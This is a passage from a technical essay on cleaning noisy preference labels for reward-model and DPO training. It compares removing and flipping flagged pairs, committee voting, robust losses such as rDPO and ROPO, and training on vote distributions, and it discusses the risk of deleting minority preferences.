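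| Prompt difficulty | 5.82 / 5.33 | 3.99 / 4.07 | 7.11 / 5.23 | 6.75 / 5.50 |

Removing flagged pairs beat flipping them in 16 of the 20 comparisons. Removing them beat no cleaning in 13 of the 20, and flipping them beat no cleaning in only three, once by 0.005 points.

The widest gap is on PKU-SafeRLHF, where majority-vote removal scored 8.48 and majority-vote flipping 3.18. It would be unwise to rely on this gap, because unanimous removal scored only 3.27, about half the score for no cleaning, even though the pairs it deletes, those that all six models reject, are a subset of the pairs that majority-vote removal deletes. Two other reward models ranked these results in the same order, so the choice of scorer doesn't explain the drop. Yeh and Li don't explain it either, and they report only one score per cell, so the cause may be large variation between training runs.

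### Why removal usually won

Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that a majority of the committee had flagged and 50 that it had not. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions with no product data. The responses to these prompts were generic or made up, and no label could make the comparison informative. Some flagged labels were also correct, so flipping made them wrong.

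This fits an earlier study of HH-RLHF. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2024) identifies six sources of unreliable labels: plain mistakes, subjective questions without context, different criteria, different thresholds for the same criterion, two harmful responses, and two wrong or irrelevant responses. Flipping a label corrects only plain mistakes. The paper attributes 28 percent of low-agreement pairs to subjectivity, 29 percent to different criteria and 37 percent to different thresholds.

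Even the example that Yeh and colleagues consider clearly mislabeled is debatable. A user who has been asking about dates says board games are a great idea and asks for "any others". The chosen response offers to invent a custom board game, and the rejected one suggests other activities. But "others" could mean other board games, so clarifying the prompt would resolve more than flipping the label.

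Much of the benefit of cleaning may come from removing poor prompts. The two methods that select prompts by their tags don't use the labels, and they keep only 6,000 prompts. On HH-RLHF that is under 4 percent of the training data, yet the resulting models scored 6.72 and 6.77, compared with 6.00 for the model trained on the full dataset. Both methods also did better than no cleaning on PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. PrefCleanBench has no control that removes pairs at random, so its results don't show how much of a detector's gain came from finding bad labels.

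Yeh and Li also varied the share of data removed from 10 to 40 percent for the reward gap and prompt difficulty detectors. They report that removing 20 to 30 percent works best. The win-or-tie results support this in five of the eight combinations of detector and dataset. By average reward, though, removing 10 percent was best in four of the eight, and on UltraFeedback, each time more data was removed by reward gap, the score fell further.

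### What a committee adds

Majority-vote removal gave the highest average reward on all four datasets. With Llama-3-8B, it beat no cleaning in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and training algorithm. The result was less consistent with other base models. All five models improved on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but only three improved on UltraFeedback and two on HelpSteer2.

A committee helps to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Suppose each of six reward models rejects a correct label 20 percent of the time. Four or more will reject the same correct label 1.7 percent of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 20 percent of the time if they always make the same mistakes. The mistakes of real committees probably overlap more than their size suggests. Three of Yeh and Li's six models build on the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that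 16 of the top 20 models on the leaderboard Yeh and Li drew from share a base model or very similar training data.

Yeh and Li suggest that the committee beats GPT-4o because it removes more pairs whose responses are both harmful. A single judge must pick one of the two bad responses, so it keeps the pair about half the time, while a committee's votes are mixed. But mixed votes don't trigger removal, which requires at least four of the six models to reject the label. If the models voted at random, that would happen only 34 percent of the time, so the committee would keep more of these pairs than the single judge. Its advantage must have another source, such as better judgement on pairs with a real difference.

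The benchmark's main limitation, which Yeh and Li acknowledge, is that nobody knows which labels are wrong, so it can't measure how many errors a method finds or how many correct labels it discards. Models also do most of the judging. GPT-4o is both a cleaner and a judge, and the reward model that scores the answers may favor the same answers as the committee. A filter that removed only correct labels from people with different preferences could therefore score well. Yeh and Li compared GPT-4o with human judges on 50 examples and found high agreement, but this comparison doesn't show whose preferences the cleaning removed.

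### When flipping works

*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that flipping labels improved its reward model. Its curators had discarded about 14 million pairs that failed checks by human annotators, AI judges or reward models. They flipped the labels of the discarded pairs in which the checks favoured the rejected response, then added those pairs back. The average score of their 8-billion-parameter reward model on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Flipping had also helped at every stage of an earlier, smaller version of the dataset.

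Flipping is safer than usual in this dataset for two reasons. The checks drew on a large set of human-verified labels, so well over half of the flags may have been right. The curators had also put all the human-labeled pairs into the first stage, which produced about 1 million pairs. Most of the flipped labels therefore didn't come from people, and reversing those couldn't erase anyone's preference.

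The same work shows how much the quality of relabelling matters. In a test on one round of curation, filtering by AI judges alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points. Human annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised it from 71.0 to 71.4. The score was 72.1 when they also had notes on what a good answer needed, and 74.2 with search engines, AI assistants and a strict protocol. Developers who pay for relabelling should therefore also fund the tools annotators need.

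### Losses that soften a label

A robust loss keeps every pair and changes how strongly each label pulls on the model. Let L(recorded) be the ordinary loss, −log σ(gap), and L(reversed) the loss for the opposite label, −log σ(−gap). Label smoothing blends the two, using one value of ε for the whole dataset:

loss = (1 − ε) · L(recorded) + ε · L(reversed)

Softening a label reduces the pull towards the recorded choice from σ(−gap) to σ(−gap) − ε. With ε at 0.1, the pull reaches zero at a gap of 2.2 and then reverses, so the model never becomes very confident in any label. Softening suits unstable labels and near-ties that a developer can't identify individually. RE-PO, described earlier, softens labels in a similar way but estimates a separate weight for each one.

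Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, point out that smoothing biases the loss. Their method, rDPO, subtracts the second term instead of adding it:

loss = [(1 − ε) · L(recorded) − ε · L(reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

If a pair's correct label has a gap of 1 and an ordinary loss of 0.31, and ε is 0.1, the rDPO loss is 0.19 when the file records the correct label and 1.44 when it records the flipped one. The average is 0.9 × 0.19 + 0.1 × 1.44 = 0.31, which equals the loss on clean data. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that this holds for any gap, and that random flips multiply their bound on the model's estimation error by 1/(1 − 2ε). The correction works only on average. It gives more pull to every recorded label, including the wrong ones, and relies on correct labels for similar pairs to outweigh them. It suits random flips at a known rate, such as those from a faulty data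 pipeline.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, reduce the pull of labels that the model strongly contradicts. With s = σ(−gap), their pull is

4α / (1 + α)² · s · (1 + α(1 − s))

where a larger α suppresses contradictions more. They mostly use α = 14. The table compares the losses, with ε at 0.1. The last column gives the share of support for A that each model would learn from many similar pairs on which 70 percent of the labels favour A:

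| Loss | Pull at a gap of 3 | Pull at 0 | Pull at −3 | Learned support for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 70% |
| Label smoothing | −0.05 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 66% |
| rDPO | 0.17 | 0.63 | 1.08 | 75% |
| ROPO | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 95% |

ROPO gives the most weight to pairs with a reward gap near zero and much less to pairs that look mislabeled. This is sensible when each pair has a right answer, but on contested pairs it turns a 70 percent majority into near-unanimity, even though it deletes no labels. rDPO does the same if the developer mistakes disagreement for noise. With ε set to 0.3 on the 70/30 pairs, it treats all the minority labels as flipped, and the reward gap grows without limit. Liang and colleagues keep some of the ordinary loss in ROPO's formula partly because its softer predictions might avoid discrimination against minorities, but with α at 14 little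 of that softness remains.

The ROPO paper flipped up to 40 percent of labels at random in three datasets and trained two models on each. In addition to using its own loss, the full ROPO method drops the 20 percent of pairs with the highest loss and generates new responses for their prompts. As the added flips in UltraFeedback rose from none to 40 percent, Mistral-7B's win rate fell from 91.1 to 87.7 percent with ROPO and from 90.6 to 82.7 percent with DPO. At the highest noise level, the ROPO loss alone reached 86.3 percent, which accounts for most of the full method's advantage over DPO.

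rDPO beat DPO in all six combinations of model and dataset at 40 percent added flips, and lost in all six when there were none. PrefCleanBench points the same way. Without cleaning, rDPO scored below DPO on all four datasets, and even with majority-vote removal it didn't catch up with DPO on uncleaned data. Noise correction seems worthwhile when random flips are common, and real preference data don't seem to be noisy in that way.

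### Split votes and close pairs

If a pair has several votes, the developer can train on their distribution. With p as the share of annotators who prefer A, the loss is

loss = −p · log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − p) · log σ(r_B − r_A)

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, derive this as the loss that training should minimise. They calculate that estimating p to within ten points takes between 28 and 97 labels per pair when p is between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the confidence required. But a developer doesn't need an accurate p for every pair. Averaging the ordinary loss over the individual votes gives exactly this formula, so the developer can simply train on every vote instead of the majority's choice, and votes on similar pairs will make up for having few votes on each one. This is the natural treatment for contested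 pairs, although the model still learns only one score per response. The distributional reward models described earlier can also represent the spread of scores.

Lin and colleagues removed pairs instead. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, ranked pairs by the absolute size of the reward gap and kept only those with the largest gaps. With Llama-2-7B, GPT-4 preferred the final model's answers to the dataset's chosen responses 80.1 percent of the time after training on all the pairs. Training on the top 60 percent raised this to 89.8 percent, while the best result with randomly chosen pairs was 80.5 percent. Mistral-7B improved from 64.3 to 75.0 percent with half the data. Lin and colleagues chose what share of pairs to keep after seeing these win rates, but the advantage over random removal is too large for that to explain the whole gain. They suggest that removing many more pairs leaves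 the reward model with an oversimplified preference.

This filter addresses near-ties but not wrong labels. Flipping a label doesn't change the absolute gap, so a wrong label with a large gap stays in the data. Contested pairs mostly stay too, since *Diverging Preferences* found that their gaps are often large.

Votes can also set the weight of a pair. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, first use annotator identities to estimate how reliable each person is and which response is truly better, allowing for ties. They drop the inferred ties and weight each remaining pair by

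½ · (tanh(1 − H) + 1)

where H is the entropy of the reliability-weighted votes, from 0 when they are unanimous to 1 when they are evenly split. (A scaling constant is set to 1 here.) A unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, and a three-to-two vote among equally reliable annotators gets 0.51. On MultiPref, the method raised a DPO-trained Llama model's length-controlled win rate from 35.6 to 38.3 percent. Without the weights it still reached 37.5, so most of the gain came from the inferred preferences. Simply dropping the labels in which annotators had expressed the least confidence gave 36.1.

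The method uses soft weights, but it also discards pairs it infers to be ties. It infers ties for 29 percent of MultiPref pairs, compared with 12 percent under a simple vote. Huang and colleagues describe the true preference as a statistical summary rather than an objectively correct answer, but their model has no category for pairs on which people consistently disagree. It will therefore treat some contested pairs as ties and discard them.

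### Deleting a minority

Suppose 10,000 prompts describe a quarrel with a friend, and each prompt has a pair of replies, one sympathetic and one practical. Eighty percent of the annotators always prefer the sympathetic reply, and the other 20 percent always prefer the practical one. Each pair gets a label from one annotator, and 5 percent of the labels flip at random.

| Recorded choice | From the majority group | From the minority group |
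|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | 7,600 correct | 100 flipped |
| Practical advice | 400 flipped | 1,900 correct |

The two responses differ in the same way in every pair, so the pairs lie close together in representation space. Each label for practical advice contradicts about 77 percent of its neighbours. A filter that removes contradictions will delete all 2,300 of these labels if it compares each one with enough neighbours, though only 17 percent of them are errors. The minority group's only remaining labels are the 100 that record its preference wrongly.

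Accuracy wouldn't reveal the loss. The reward model scores the more sympathetic response higher in every pair both before and after cleaning, so it matches 77 percent of held-out labels either way. If the developer also cleans the test set with the same filter, accuracy rises to 100 percent.

Knowing which annotator gave each label prevents this, because comparing each label with that annotator's other labels would find most of the 500 flips and leave both preferences in place.

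*WorldPM* (2025), a study of reward models trained on forum votes, abandons filtering for a related reason. Removing pairs whose votes contradicted a 72-billion-parameter reward model raised a model's RewardBench score from 69.0 to 85.4 on Quora data, but only from 84.4 to 84.9 on Stack Exchange data. Models trained on the removed Stack Exchange pairs learned almost the reverse preferences, scoring 15.8 on RewardBench in the most extreme group. *WorldPM* concludes that the contradictions reflect genuine preferences and that filtering trains a model to copy the filtering model's preferences. The second conclusion is sound, but the first doesn't follow, because careless labels selected for contradicting the reward model would give much the same result.

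Some developers keep the pairs that most filters remove. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) describes training a reward model for a minority group only on the labels that disagree with a general reward model, which leaves a half to a third of the group's data. This avoids training on preferences that everyone shares, but it raises the share of mistaken labels. If the group truly differs from the general model on 30 percent of pairs and 5 percent of its labels are flipped by mistake, flipped labels make up 11 percent of those kept.

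A reasonable reply to the worry about minorities is that some policies have to be uniform. A chatbot shouldn't give out a singer's home address because 30 percent of annotators would like it to. If the other 70 percent prefer refusal, the ordinary loss already ranks it first, and deleting the minority's labels widens the gap between the two scores. The wider gap can matter because at 70/30 the gap is 0.85, so a harmful answer that earns one extra point for its length or detail would overtake the refusal. Developers have good reason to remove or relabel dissenting choices in such cases, but they should write the rule down and apply it to every pair it covers rather than let a detector classify the dissenters as noise. Choosing between sympathy and practical advice needs no such rule, because the model can ask what the user wants.

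### Matching the treatment to the problem

Some inconsistency comes from the question the annotators had to answer. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes a small study in which 20 participants judged three responses to each prompt separately, as acceptable or not. They accepted 625 of 963, or almost two of the three on average. A forced choice would have recorded one winner each time and hidden any other acceptable response. Relabelling should therefore allow "both are good" and "both are bad" as well as a preference for one response.

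| What the developer knows | Treatment | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| People have confirmed that the label is wrong | Flip it, or remove the pair if neither response is useful | Flipping similar pairs that nobody has checked |
| A detector has flagged the pair, but nobody has checked it | Relabel it if affordable; otherwise reduce its weight according to the error rate in an audited sample | Flipping, unless well over half of the audited flags were wrong labels |
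| Labels flipped at random at a known rate | Use rDPO on the whole dataset | Counting disagreement as part of the flip rate |
| The pair is contested | Keep every vote and the annotators' identities, and train on the distribution | Majority labels, neighbour filters and ROPO |
| The label is unstable | Ask the same annotator again, train on the share of each answer, or smooth the label | Treating one answer as a minority view |
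| The pair is a near-tie | Record a tie or remove the pair | Paying for more forced choices |
| The prompt has two readings | Clarify it, then collect new responses and labels | Flipping the label to fit one reading |
| Both responses are bad | Replace one with a better response or remove the pair | Forcing a choice |
| The policy must be uniform | Write the rule, relabel under it and keep the original votes | Recording the dissenting labels as errors |
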